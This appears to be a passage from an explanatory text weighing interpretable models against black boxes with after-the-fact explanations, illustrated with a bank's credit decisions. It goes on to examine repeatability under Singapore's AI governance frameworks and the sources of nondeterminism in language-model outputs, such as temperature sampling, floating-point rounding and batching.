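The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. She argues that after-the-fact explanations must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the black box would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the black box. She adds that a dataset usually allows many models with about the same accuracy, in which case at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. She concludes that, for high-stakes decisions, organisations should find and use that model instead of explaining a black box.

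The complaint that explanations are unfaithful is fair when an explanation is meant to stand in for the whole model. It is too strong for single decisions, where a counterfactual can be exactly right without copying the network. Even so, most after-the-fact explanations leave something out, and the person who receives one can't tell what is missing.

Her conclusion also depends on the interpretable model being about as accurate as the black box, and her policy proposals allow for this. One would bar the use of a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an equally good interpretable model exists. A milder one would require an organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The milder proposal would take a bank little effort, and the bank would find out whether its own data involve a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

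Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. She compares it with a list of three rules that a program found in records from Florida. The list predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It was about as accurate as COMPAS. The maker of COMPAS keeps the formula secret, so outsiders don't know how complex it is. The example therefore shows that a readable model can match a secret one, but it is weaker evidence about models that stay unreadable even after full disclosure.

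### The Rashomon set

Breiman's essay also described the phenomenon that Rudin relies on. There are 142,506 ways to choose five of 30 features for a linear score, and Breiman observed that many such choices often fit the data almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same death.

The Rashomon set is the set of all models that are nearly as good as the best one:

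R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

Here F is the class of models being considered, L(f) is the error rate of model f, f* is the best model in the class, and ε is the extra error allowed. If the best model is wrong on 15% of loans and ε is half a percentage point, the set contains every model in F with an error rate up to 15.5%.

A bank often has to accept some tolerance anyway, because it can't measure error rates precisely. If it tests a model on 2,000 past loans and finds an error rate of 15%, the standard error of that rate is √(0.15 × 0.85 / 2,000), or about 0.8 percentage points. Testing two models on the same loans makes the comparison more precise, but a half-point difference could still easily be due to chance.

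There is good evidence that a large set of different models can perform about equally well on the same data. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) examines which of many similarly accurate additive models, each producing different-looking charts, suits a particular user. A bank with several such models can pick the one its loan officers find easiest to read and lose almost no accuracy.

A large set of equally accurate models may not contain a simple one. If an engineer shuffles the units within a layer of the bank's network, which has two hidden layers of 100 units, and moves their weights with them, the output stays the same. This gives 100! × 100! parameter settings, all equally accurate and equally unreadable. Many networks can also separate the two circles from the earlier experiment, but no weighted sum of a point's two coordinates can. Once someone adds distance from the centre as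 a feature, a single cut-off separates them. A simple model may therefore exist only after a person has found the right feature, and Rudin limits her claim about similar accuracy to structured data with meaningful features.

In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2022), Lesia Semenova, Rudin and Ronald Parr proved that, under certain conditions, a large Rashomon set contains simpler models. They also found that when the set makes up a large share of the model class, different learning methods tend to perform alike. So if a bank finds that boosted trees, a neural network and logistic regression all reach about the same accuracy, it is probably worth looking for a simpler model. If one method is far ahead, the search is less promising.

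### The pneumonia patients

In the 1990s, US researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe this work in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015).

The neural networks predicted best, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. For example, a model might give risks of 60 and 30 to two patients who died, and 40, 20 and 10 to three who survived. It ordered five of the six possible pairs correctly, so its AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

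A rule-learning program trained on the same data produced a rule, readable by anyone, that patients with asthma have a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The pattern in the records was real because hospitals had usually admitted asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A system that used the prediction to decide who could go home might have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that had kept them alive.

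The neural network had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it by inspecting the network. The researchers could have corrected for asthma, but they worried more about similar errors that no readable rule had revealed, so they decided not to use the network on patients.

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model that included terms for some pairs of features. Its AUC was about 0.86, slightly higher than a random forest's. It also learned the asthma pattern, but as a separate term in the score, which an expert could remove or change without affecting the others. Deleting the asthma column before training would have been less safe, because the model could have learned the same pattern from other columns correlated with asthma.

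Testing for accuracy would not have caught this error. The test patients had received the same care as the training patients, so a model that treated asthma as protective scored better on them. A bank can run into the same problem. If its staff used to give people with missed payments smaller loans and call them every month, those people may have defaulted less often than other borrowers. A model trained on the bank's records could then treat missed payments as a good sign and recommend large loans without the calls.

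The case is weaker evidence against after-the-fact tools. SHAP values averaged over many patients might well have shown that asthma lowered the network's risk scores. The doctors also noticed the rule because it contradicted what they already knew, and a wrong rule about an obscure blood test might have gone unnoticed. Still, the case supports Rudin's further point that people who can read a model find faults in the data and fix them, so the finished system may be more accurate than the first version. Benchmarks that score each model after a single round of training don't measure this benefit.

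### Comparisons on tables of data

Simple models have often done well on data in tables, such as loan files. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. If 20% of a bank's borrowers default, for example, predicting that everyone will repay is wrong 20% of the time. If the best complex model cuts this error rate to 12%, a simple model that achieves 90% of the improvement is wrong 12.8% of the time.

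Elhadri and colleagues tested both black-box and readable models while evaluating their network with labelled features. The table below compares the best of three black boxes (a random forest, boosted trees and a neural network) with the better of two readable models (logistic regression and a decision tree). The scores are macro F1, which is the average of F1 over the possible outcomes. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of positive predictions that are right and R is the share of actual positives that the model finds.

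| Task | Cases | Best black box | Better readable model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit applicants | 1,000 | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.015 |
| Bank customers who leave | 10,000 | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.016 |
| Income above a threshold | 48,842 | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.028 |
| Spam | 4,601 | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.036 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.042 |
| Forest cover types | 581,012 | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.098 |
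| Phases of a gesture | 9,873 | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.190 |

On the credit data, logistic regression beat two of the three black boxes and came close to the third. With only 1,000 applicants, a gap of 0.015 may be noise. But the gaps on the forest cover and gesture data are large, so a simple model won't necessarily match a black box on tabular data. Elhadri and colleagues didn't include an additive model, which might have narrowed some of the gaps.

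The size of the gap also depends on the measure and the readable model chosen. An earlier paper on the same method, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert's *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks for Tabular Data* (2025), gives both accuracy and F1 for the customers who leave. Logistic regression trails a random forest by about 5 points in accuracy (80.8% against 86.2%), but by almost 15 points in F1 (0.601 against 0.747). The decision tree trails the forest by just over 1 point on both measures (84.9% and 0.735). A bank that tried only logistic regression would therefore overestimate how much performance it loses by choosing a readable model.

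Additive models are usually the strongest readable candidates for tabular data. Seet and colleagues judge them competitive with neural networks on such data, particularly small datasets, but less accurate where combinations of many features dominate. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues evaluated a new generation of these models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (2025). Billa and colleagues describe the results as strong evidence against the trade-off, but note that the study used a narrow set of data and left out other readable methods. They also note that its interpretability criteria ranked decision trees low, although most people consider them easy to read.

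Billa and colleagues ran their own, much larger comparison in 2026, on 137 regression datasets, where the model predicts a number, and 79 classification datasets, where it chooses between two outcomes. They conclude that modern interpretable models can achieve competitive accuracy. Their study included no black boxes, so it can't show how large the accuracy gap is, but it does show which interpretable models a black box should have to beat. In regression, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (a search for a short formula that fits the data) did best, and ordinary linear models were near the bottom. In classification, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, and the results of most other methods overlapped. Lending decisions are usually classification, so a bank would have to try several methods.

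Their results also show that, within one class of model, simpler models can predict nearly as well as more complex ones. Linear models with fewer terms predicted about as well as full ones. A program that searches for the smallest good decision tree produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with only slightly worse predictions, but training took about 100 times as long. The extra time is unlikely to matter to a bank that trains its credit model a few times a year.

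### A black box with explanations, or an additive model?

Selbæk and Hammer, who rebuilt models from their explanations, also compared the rebuilt versions with the real outcomes. They averaged the AUC over the classification datasets in their study, eight in all, and over four kinds of black box:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box | 0.917 |
| Additive model with one smooth curve per feature | 0.900 |
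| Model rebuilt from SHAP values | 0.895 |
| Linear model | 0.883 |

The black box puts 83 out of 1,000 pairs in the wrong order and the additive model 100. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that choosing a readable model does reduce accuracy here. Since the SHAP version does nearly as well as the additive model, they argue that an organisation can use a black box with explanations, keep its extra accuracy and lose little of what an additive model would have shown. They say their results don't settle the dispute with Rudin but "lean the other way".

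That conclusion is hard to accept for individual decisions, because the black box gets its extra accuracy from combinations of features. If it rejects an applicant whom the additive model would have accepted, a letter with one line per feature leaves out the combination that made the difference. The explanations are nearly as informative as the additive model on average, but they are least informative in the cases where the black box is more accurate. Selbæk and Hammer acknowledge that their scores don't cover whether a person can audit or contest a decision.

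The gap of 0.017 is also uncertain. The additive model had no terms for pairs of features, and adding them might have closed part of the gap. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI): from inherent explainability to large language models* (2025), a survey, describes work in which such terms substantially improved accuracy while the model stayed interpretable. However, 0.917 is an average over four kinds of black box, and a bank would use the best one, so the gap could be larger in practice. Results also varied much more between datasets than between repeated runs on the same dataset.

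### Images, text and open-ended tasks

Most of this evidence is about data in tables, where each column already means something. A single pixel in a photograph means almost nothing, so a readable model working from pixels has no meaningful features to use. Seet and colleagues say that decision trees can't outperform neural networks on very large datasets with poorly defined features. Neural networks have the advantage because they build their own features from the raw data, but people can't read those features.

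*This Looks Like That* (2019), by Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues, describes a readable model for images. It identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photo with parts of training photos and adding up the similarities, so a user can see, for example, which wing in the training photos the bird's wing resembled. Its accuracy was close to that of comparable black boxes. But a deep network still computes the similarities, and it may match two wings because of their colour, their shape or the lighting.

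Some text tasks are easier for readable models. The spam dataset in the table above mostly records how often certain words and characters occur, and logistic regression scored 0.921 on it, compared with 0.957 for boosted trees. But no points card can summarise a contract or answer a customer's letter. Open-ended tasks like these usually have no readable model to compare with, so nobody can say how much less accurate an explainable model would be.

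A bank can still use a language model just to read an applicant's letter and fill in a field such as "has a permanent job: yes", then let a points card make the decision. A loan officer can check that field against the letter. This approach works only if the bank can list in advance the facts it wants from the letter, and the bank gives up whatever the model might have learned from the rest.

### When a small gap matters

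Suppose a bank decides 200,000 applications a year, and its neural network is half a percentage point more accurate than its points card. The network would make 1,000 more correct decisions each year. Whether that justifies giving up a readable model depends on how much harm the errors cause and who suffers it.

An average can also hide a large gap for a small group. If all 1,000 of those decisions concern the 10,000 applicants with short credit histories, the network is 10 percentage points more accurate than the points card for them and no better for anyone else. The bank might then look for a feature or a pair term that improves accuracy for this group before it gives up on readable models.

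Rare outcomes make averages even less informative. If one transaction in 500 is fraudulent, a model that labels every transaction legitimate is 99.8% accurate. A perfect model would beat it by only 0.2 percentage points.

In other cases, a small gap in accuracy matters little because it may be within measurement error, or may disappear when the economy changes and new borrowers no longer resemble old ones. Billa and colleagues tested their methods on data that was intentionally different from the training data. In regression, the leading methods mostly kept their places, but decision trees and a flexible polynomial model dropped in the rankings, while a simpler linear model held up better.

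The choice of features can matter as much as the choice of model. Rossberg and colleagues asked people how well they understood the features in two datasets, one about telephone customers and one about smokers. They then picked the ten most useful features and kept the five that people understood best. They report that accuracy stayed high, but they haven't yet tested whether users understand the resulting explanations better.

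*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a linear model or a tree, moving on to an additive model, and measuring how much each increase in complexity improves performance. A bank that does this learns how much accuracy it would lose by choosing an explainable model. If the additive model is as accurate as a neural network on the bank's loans, including for applicants with short credit histories, the bank has little reason to use the network. If the network is clearly more accurate, the bank has to weigh the extra errors an explainable model would make against being unable to give reasons for the network's decisions.

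## What repeatability means and how it is tested

A bank that keeps a black-box model for its accuracy still has to respond when customers and supervisors ask for reasons. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020) is voluntary guidance from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) for organisations that use AI at scale. Under paragraph 3.30, where explainability "cannot practicably be achieved given the state of technology", an organisation can consider documenting the repeatability of the model's results, meaning the model's "ability to consistently perform an action or make a decision, given the same scenario". For a refused applicant, the bank would document that the same file leads to a refusal every time.

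### Paragraph 3.30

PDPC warns that repeatability is not equivalent to explainability, and suggests only that some assurance of consistency could give users more confidence. But paragraph 3.25, which lists the measures that matter most, includes "explainability (or repeatability, when using models that are not easily explained)", so PDPC does treat repeatability as a substitute there. For a model that nobody can explain, PDPC also suggests building trust by explaining what part the model's predictions play in the decision.

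Paragraph 3.30 lists five helpful practices:

- Assess repeatability in live commercial use.
- Test for counterfactual fairness, by checking that the decision stays the same when a sensitive attribute such as race or gender changes.
- Work out how to identify and handle exceptions, where decisions don't repeat.
- Handle those exceptions in line with the organisation's policies, perhaps with a model that can recognise new variables in a case and point them out to a person.
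- Identify and account for changes over time, so that a model trained on time-sensitive data stays relevant.

Only the assessment in live use measures repeatability as PDPC defines it. The fairness test changes the case instead of repeating it, and keeping a model relevant usually means changing it, which will change some of its results. A bank could complete the whole list and end up documenting several different properties.

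The practice on exceptions exists because some systems are random by design. A bank might lend to a randomly chosen one in 100 of the applicants its model rejects, to find out how many would have repaid. The same file could then get two different answers even though the system is working as intended.

### AI Verify

Singapore's later testing framework, AI Verify, is a checklist that companies can use to assess their systems against 11 principles. For cases where nobody can explain how a black box produced a particular output, it lists accountability and transparent communication as alternatives, but not repeatability. Under the framework, a company that picks a less explainable model should document its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs.

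The checklist covers repeatability in a separate part, together with reproducibility. The engineering reason given there is that people need to be able to make an error happen again to find its cause. Under check 3.6.1, the company runs the model several times on the same input and checks whether the outputs fall within limits the system's owner accepts. The check doesn't apply when the model is due for retraining.

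Separating the two seems right, since an engineer needs to recreate errors in explainable models too. But under check 3.6.1, the owner chooses the number of runs and the limits. Suppose the bank, whose cut-off is 30, accepts a variation of 2 points either way. The applicant's score of 20 could vary from 18 to 22, and she would be refused every time. Someone who scores 30 could get anything from 28 to 32, and so would get the loan on some runs but not others, yet the model would still pass the check. For decisions about people, the limit should apply to the decision as well as the score.

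### What repeatability is not

People easily confuse repeatability with several other properties, and a model can have it without having any of them.

PDPC defines reproducibility as an independent team's ability to get the same results using the same method and the organisation's documentation. If the bank's only copy of its model sits on an old server and the engineer who built it left no notes, the model may refuse the applicant every time the bank reruns the application, but no outside team could reproduce that result.

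Robustness means that a system still works correctly when it gets invalid input or runs under stress. If a clerk types the applicant's debt ratio as 400% instead of 40%, the toy model gives her 50 + 30 − 400 − 20 = −340 points. The result is repeatable because the model gives the same score on every run, but a robust system would have flagged the entry.

Stability under retraining concerns whether decisions stay the same when the bank trains the model again. Two networks trained on the same loans from different random starting values might each classify 85% of borrowers correctly and still disagree on up to 30% of them, if their errors fall on different people. One network might always refuse the applicant and the other always accept her. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which researchers trained the same neural network several times under identical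 settings and got substantially different parameters and outputs.

Repeatability only requires that the same applicant get the same result each time, so a repeatable model can still treat similar applicants differently. Suppose two people each have one missed payment and a debt ratio of 40%. Under the small decision tree from earlier, the one who earns 4,000 a month gets the loan and the one who earns 3,999 doesn't, however often the bank runs their files.

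### A test for one refusal

The bank can test whether its refusal repeats as follows:

1. Save the case exactly as the model received it. For a language model, this means the whole text, including the bank's instructions and any documents the system looked up.
2. Record the model's version and settings, and keep them the same throughout.
3. Run the case many times under the conditions in which the bank really uses the model, at busy and quiet hours and on every server.
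4. Count the runs whose decision differs from the one the bank sent her.

If all the runs agree, the deviation rate may still not be zero. When each run has a probability p of deviating, the chance that none of n runs deviates is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95% confidence, the bank can rule out any rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

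| Runs, all in agreement | Highest deviation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

If all 300 runs agree, the bank can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of deviation is below 1%. This means that if the true rate were 1% or more, all 300 runs would agree less than 5% of the time. If 3 of the 300 runs deviate, the measured rate is 1%, and the bank can rule out only rates above about 2.6% at the same confidence level.

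The formula assumes that the runs are independent and that they resemble the runs to which the bank will apply the result. If the servers are busy a tenth of the time, and the output deviates in one run out of five during those periods and never otherwise, the overall deviation rate is 2%. But 300 runs at three in the morning, when the servers are quiet, would all give the same output. A service that stores its reply to a question may also send that reply 300 times, which amounts to a single run. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) tested only models with public parameters, partly because commercial services may use undisclosed caches of this kind.

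The result also holds only for this applicant's file. The bank could learn about its applicants in general by rerunning 300 randomly chosen files once each. If no decision changes, the average rate of changed decisions across all applicants is probably below 1%, but an average can hide a few very unstable cases. If one applicant in 100 has a borderline file whose decision is equally likely to go either way, the average rate is 0.5%, and there is a 22% chance that a test of 300 files will show no changes. The bank should therefore include extra files from near the cut-off.

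### Models that repeat by construction

A points card, a decision tree, a set of boosted trees or a neural network with fixed parameters is a formula, so the same inputs give the same score. This is why the auditor with the pocket calculator could recompute the bank's score exactly. Once engineers stop changing the parameters, such a model is almost certain to pass a repeatability test. We learn very little about the model from that, because a rule that refused people according to the last digit of their phone number would pass too.

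A failed test is more informative than a passed one, because the fault probably lies in the system around the model. One of the bank's four servers may still be running last month's version, so a quarter of the runs come out differently. The system may also look up a feature again for each run, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account, so the case changes without anyone noticing. Different machines may round a network's score differently, but a shift of a millionth of a point matters only to an applicant who is almost exactly at the cut-off.

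### Random draws and temperature

Language models often fail the test, and in ordinary use they are meant to vary. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. A program then draws the next token at random with these probabilities.

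Suppose the model has read the applicant's file and only two tokens have any real chance of coming next, "refuse" with a score of 2 and "approve" with a score of 1.

| Temperature | Refuse | Approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 2 | 62% | 38% |

At temperature 1, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "refuse" if the number is below 0.73. In a test of 300 runs, it would approve her about 80 times.

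The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, a program whose numbers look random but follow from a starting value called the seed. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) point out in their tutorial, *The Token Not Taken*, that random sampling can therefore be exactly repeatable. Two copies of a model with the same text, settings and seed write the same tokens, as long as they also calculate the same probabilities. Fixing the seed would let the bank pass its test, but the refusal would be just as much a matter of luck. With another seed, the applicant might have got the loan, and she would then have got it on every rerun.

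The bank could also run the model 11 times and use the majority decision. This lowers her chance of approval from 27% to about 5%, so the decision repeats much more often, but it takes 11 times as much computing.

This kind of variation also interferes with the fairness test in paragraph 3.30. If the bank runs her file once unchanged and once with a different gender, the two decisions will differ 39% of the time at temperature 1, even if gender has no effect. The bank needs to run each version many times before it can attribute a difference in decisions to gender.

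Pinhanez and colleagues at IBM measured how much real models' answers vary. They asked each model every question on a multiple-choice test ten times and called the model consistent on a question if at least nine answers agreed. The table shows the share of questions on which each of four models they tested was consistent. The number at the end of each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

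| Model | Temperature 0.3 | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53% | 25% | 11% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B Instruct | 96% | 91% | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 96% | 94% |

The larger models did much better, although the study included only three of them. Pinhanez and colleagues call their pass mark "0.99-consistency", but ten runs can't establish a rate of 99%. The mark is lenient, since a model that deviates on a question in one run out of ten still has a 74% chance of passing with nine or ten matching answers.

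Most of this variation was not visible in the total scores. At temperature 0.7, Llama 3 8B got about 52% of the questions right in every round, give or take half a percentage point, but it was consistent on only a quarter of the questions. A bank that checks only whether overall accuracy is stable could miss that individual customers get different answers from one run to the next.

### Rounding, and other people's requests

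At temperature zero the program skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, so the same file should always give the same text. In practice the text often varies, and the differences begin in how the computer adds numbers.

In exact arithmetic, the order in which numbers are added doesn't affect the total. In a computer it can, because the computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each step. For example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 typically comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. If a computer keeps only three digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 again leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, added eight numbers whose true sum is zero in 10,000 random orders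 and got 102 different totals, all tiny.

The order of the additions can change from one run to the next because companies that run language models process requests from several customers together, in a batch, to make full use of their chips. When the batch is large, each part of the chip can work through complete sums, but when it is small, the software may split a long sum into pieces to keep the whole chip in use, and then add up the pieces. This changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. So the scores for the applicant's file depend very slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same moment, although no information from those requests enters hers.

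*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead attributes the changing order to a chip's parallel calculations, which may finish in a different order each time. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this explanation and disputes it. The operations that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which calculation finishes first, and the company got identical results when it repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on one chip. Given the same set of requests, the server would produce the same outputs again. Its outputs look random to each customer because no customer controls what the others send. The objection is convincing on this point, and both sides agree that rounding is the underlying cause.

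### A thousand answers about Richard Feynman

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab tested the repeatability of Qwen3-235B, a large model with public parameters. The researchers sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one occurred 78 times.

All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Once one token differs, the model generates the next from a different text, so the answers can diverge further. Both versions are true, so a test that compares texts word for word would count a failure that a reader might not care about. If the model has to end with "approve" or "refuse", the bank should compare both the texts and the decisions, because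 a decision can stay the same while the reasoning changes.

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the attention part of the model, this means cutting long sums into pieces of fixed size. A sum over 1,000 items is always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232, whereas ordinary software might split it into four pieces of 250 one time and differently the next. With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

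The remedy slows the model down. In a separate trial with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the remedy and 42 seconds with an improved one. Thinking Machines Lab says it had put little effort into optimising the code, so engineers could probably reduce the time further. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building on the same work in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models.

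### How many digits the computer keeps

Rounding less also reduces variation. Yuan and colleagues compared three number formats with different precision. BF16, a common choice for language models, stores 7 binary digits of a number's fractional part, while FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23. In BF16, the number 1.00012 becomes 1.

One study ran four models at temperature zero on mathematics and programming problems, in 12 set-ups that combined two types of chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. For one small reasoning model on a set of 500 mathematics problems, at least two set-ups produced different text for more than 90% of the problems in the 16-bit format BF16, but for only 2.2% in the 32-bit format FP32.

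Some of these differences changed the final answers. On a 30-problem competition, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points (nearly three problems) across the set-ups in BF16, and zero in FP32. Its answers varied in length by about 9,000 tokens. For the two models that don't write out long reasoning, the standard deviation of accuracy was below 2 points.

A small difference in probability can change a model's answer. In one example, a model answered the same question differently in two set-ups. Where the answers first differed, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one set-up. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The program chose the more likely token both times, so it chose "have" in the second set-up by a margin of 0.01 percentage points.

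FP32 takes twice the memory and twice the time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the parameters in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and it needed 34% less memory than full FP32. Finer rounding makes near-ties less likely to resolve differently between runs, but it can't guarantee identical output. Fixing the order of addition ensures identical output as long as the hardware and software stay the same.

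### Close calls

In a study published in January 2026, Fu and colleagues looked at the probabilities instead of the text. They tested four models of 8 to 12 billion parameters on four kinds of chip, three from Nvidia and one from Huawei, and ran each question 50 times in batches with other questions. Most probabilities, including those near 0 or 1, hardly changed between runs, but those between about 0.1 and 0.9 varied noticeably. The pattern was similar across all models and chips, and across four versions of one model ranging from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

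The softmax formula explains this. With two possible tokens, the probability of one depends only on the gap between their scores. If rounding widens the gap by 0.1, a probability of 50% becomes 52.5%, but a probability of 99% becomes only 99.1%. The same rounding error therefore matters only when the two tokens are almost equally likely.

Rounding is very unlikely to change the decision if the language model gives "refuse" a probability of 99.9% for the applicant's file, but at 50.1% the decision may depend on how busy the server is. Fu and colleagues suggest that one run might be enough to estimate how sensitive an output is, because the probabilities show where the model's options were nearly tied. A bank could use this estimate to pick out the files that need 300 runs or a human decision, if its supplier lets it see the probabilities.

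Longer outputs are also less repeatable, because each token is another chance for the text to differ between runs. Suppose each token has a one in 1,000 chance of coming out differently. A three-token answer then changes in 0.3% of runs, but a 2,000-token reasoning text changes in 86%. Asking the model for a single word would make its decisions more repeatable, but the loan officer would lose the written reasoning, which can at least be checked against the file.

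Yuan and colleagues found more variation with small batches, and Fu and colleagues found more with large ones, but the two studies varied different things. At each batch size, Yuan and colleagues changed the number of chips, whereas Fu and colleagues kept to one chip and ran other questions alongside. A bank can't use either result to choose a batch size, so it has to test its own set-up. The models in both studies are also small by 2026 standards, and Thinking Machines Lab's much larger model is a single case.

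### When the model itself changes

All of this assumes the bank is running the same model each time. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a provider can update a model or change the systems behind it, and that setting the temperature to zero does not prevent this. After such a change, passing a repeatability test in March does not show that the model that refuses someone in April is repeatable, even if the product keeps the same name.

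A bank can watch for such changes by rerunning a fixed set of files every week. If the number of changed decisions has been zero or one for months and then jumps to 15, something has probably changed on the provider's side. Fu and colleagues cite research that similarly compares outputs to detect whether a provider has switched customers to a cheaper version of a model.

AI Verify includes a more direct safeguard for models that a company controls itself. The company records the code, parameters and data behind each version, logs when it put each version into use, and keeps all inputs and outputs for a reasonable time. If a bank refuses an applicant and she complains six months later, the bank can find the version it used and run her file through it again.

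Continual learning makes even this difficult, because the model goes on adjusting its parameters while in use and there may be no settled version to test. Suppose the toy model learns from each new default and raises the deduction for a missed payment from 10 points to 10.5. Someone with one missed payment who scored exactly 30 last week now scores 29.5 and no longer gets the loan. PDPC warns organisations that such models may behave unpredictably, but it also recommends regular tuning so that models keep up with changes in customers' behaviour. The bank can tune its model regularly and still test its repeatability if it updates the model in separate steps, saves each version and tests it before use, but this is hard if the model changes after every loan.

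More things vary when the language model is part of an agent, a system that also looks up records and takes actions. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer-support agent in which a difference of a few tokens turns an order lookup into an escalation to a human. In a bank, an agent might fetch the applicant's full credit history in one run and decide without it in another. Databases and web pages also change between runs, and fixing the seed does not prevent this. The bank can replay saved copies of everything the agent looked up to find out where the variation comes from, but it has to keep the live sources connected to find out what customers experience.

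It is less clear how much of this a customer of a commercial service can control. Hydari and Iqbal wrote in July 2026 that some services let customers set something like a seed, but may promise repeatable output only on a best-effort basis because the infrastructure can change. They cite OpenAI documentation from 2023, so a bank should check its own provider's current terms. They add that a seed usually can't remove variation from batching and rounding on the provider's servers. A bank that needs its language model to repeat its output exactly may therefore have to run a model with public parameters on its own machines, where it can fix the version, the number format and the order of addition.

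## What repeatability can and cannot replace

Suppose the bank has run the refused applicant's file through its model 300 times and got a refusal every time. It could put that in her letter. Whether she should find it reassuring depends on an argument that PDPC leaves mostly unstated when it suggests that consistency could give people more confidence in a model nobody can explain:

1. A process that treats the same case the same way is not arbitrary.
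2. People can reasonably rely on a process that is not arbitrary.
3. So repeatability supports trust in a process, even without an explanation.

The conclusion follows from the two premises. Both premises sound plausible, but they are true only in a weak sense, which is not enough for the applicant.

### A table of coin tosses

The bank could toss a coin once for each applicant, with heads meaning a loan and tails a refusal, and record the results in a table. If the applicant got tails and the bank processed her application 3,000 times, it would look up her row and refuse her every time.

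The table would also pass the fairness test that PDPC lists under repeatability. If the bank changes the gender in her file, the result stays the same, because the toss had nothing to do with gender. An outside team with a copy of the table could reproduce every decision. Yet there is no reason for her refusal except that the coin came up tails. This differs from a neural network, where the reasons may be too complicated for anyone to state.

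Two people with identical finances can get different tosses in the table, so it arguably doesn't treat the same case the same way. The bank can fix this by tossing once for each possible file rather than each person. Everyone with an income of 3,000, a debt ratio of 40% and two missed payments then gets the same result, such as tails. But someone who earns 3,001 gets a separate toss, and the bank still has no reasons for its decisions.

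A decision can be arbitrary because it might have gone the other way on another run, or because nothing about the case supports it. Repeatability rules out the first kind of arbitrariness but has no bearing on the second, which is probably what a refused applicant would complain about.

Storing the coin tosses may make things worse for the applicant. If the bank tossed a new coin every month, she could apply again and have an even chance of approval. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) reports a similar point by Creel and Hellman about hiring. One employer's odd criteria do little harm, because applicants can go elsewhere, but if every employer uses the same system, some people can't get hired anywhere. If five banks each have their own table of tosses, the applicant has a 1 in 32 chance of being turned down by all of them, but if they share a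 table, the chance is 1 in 2.

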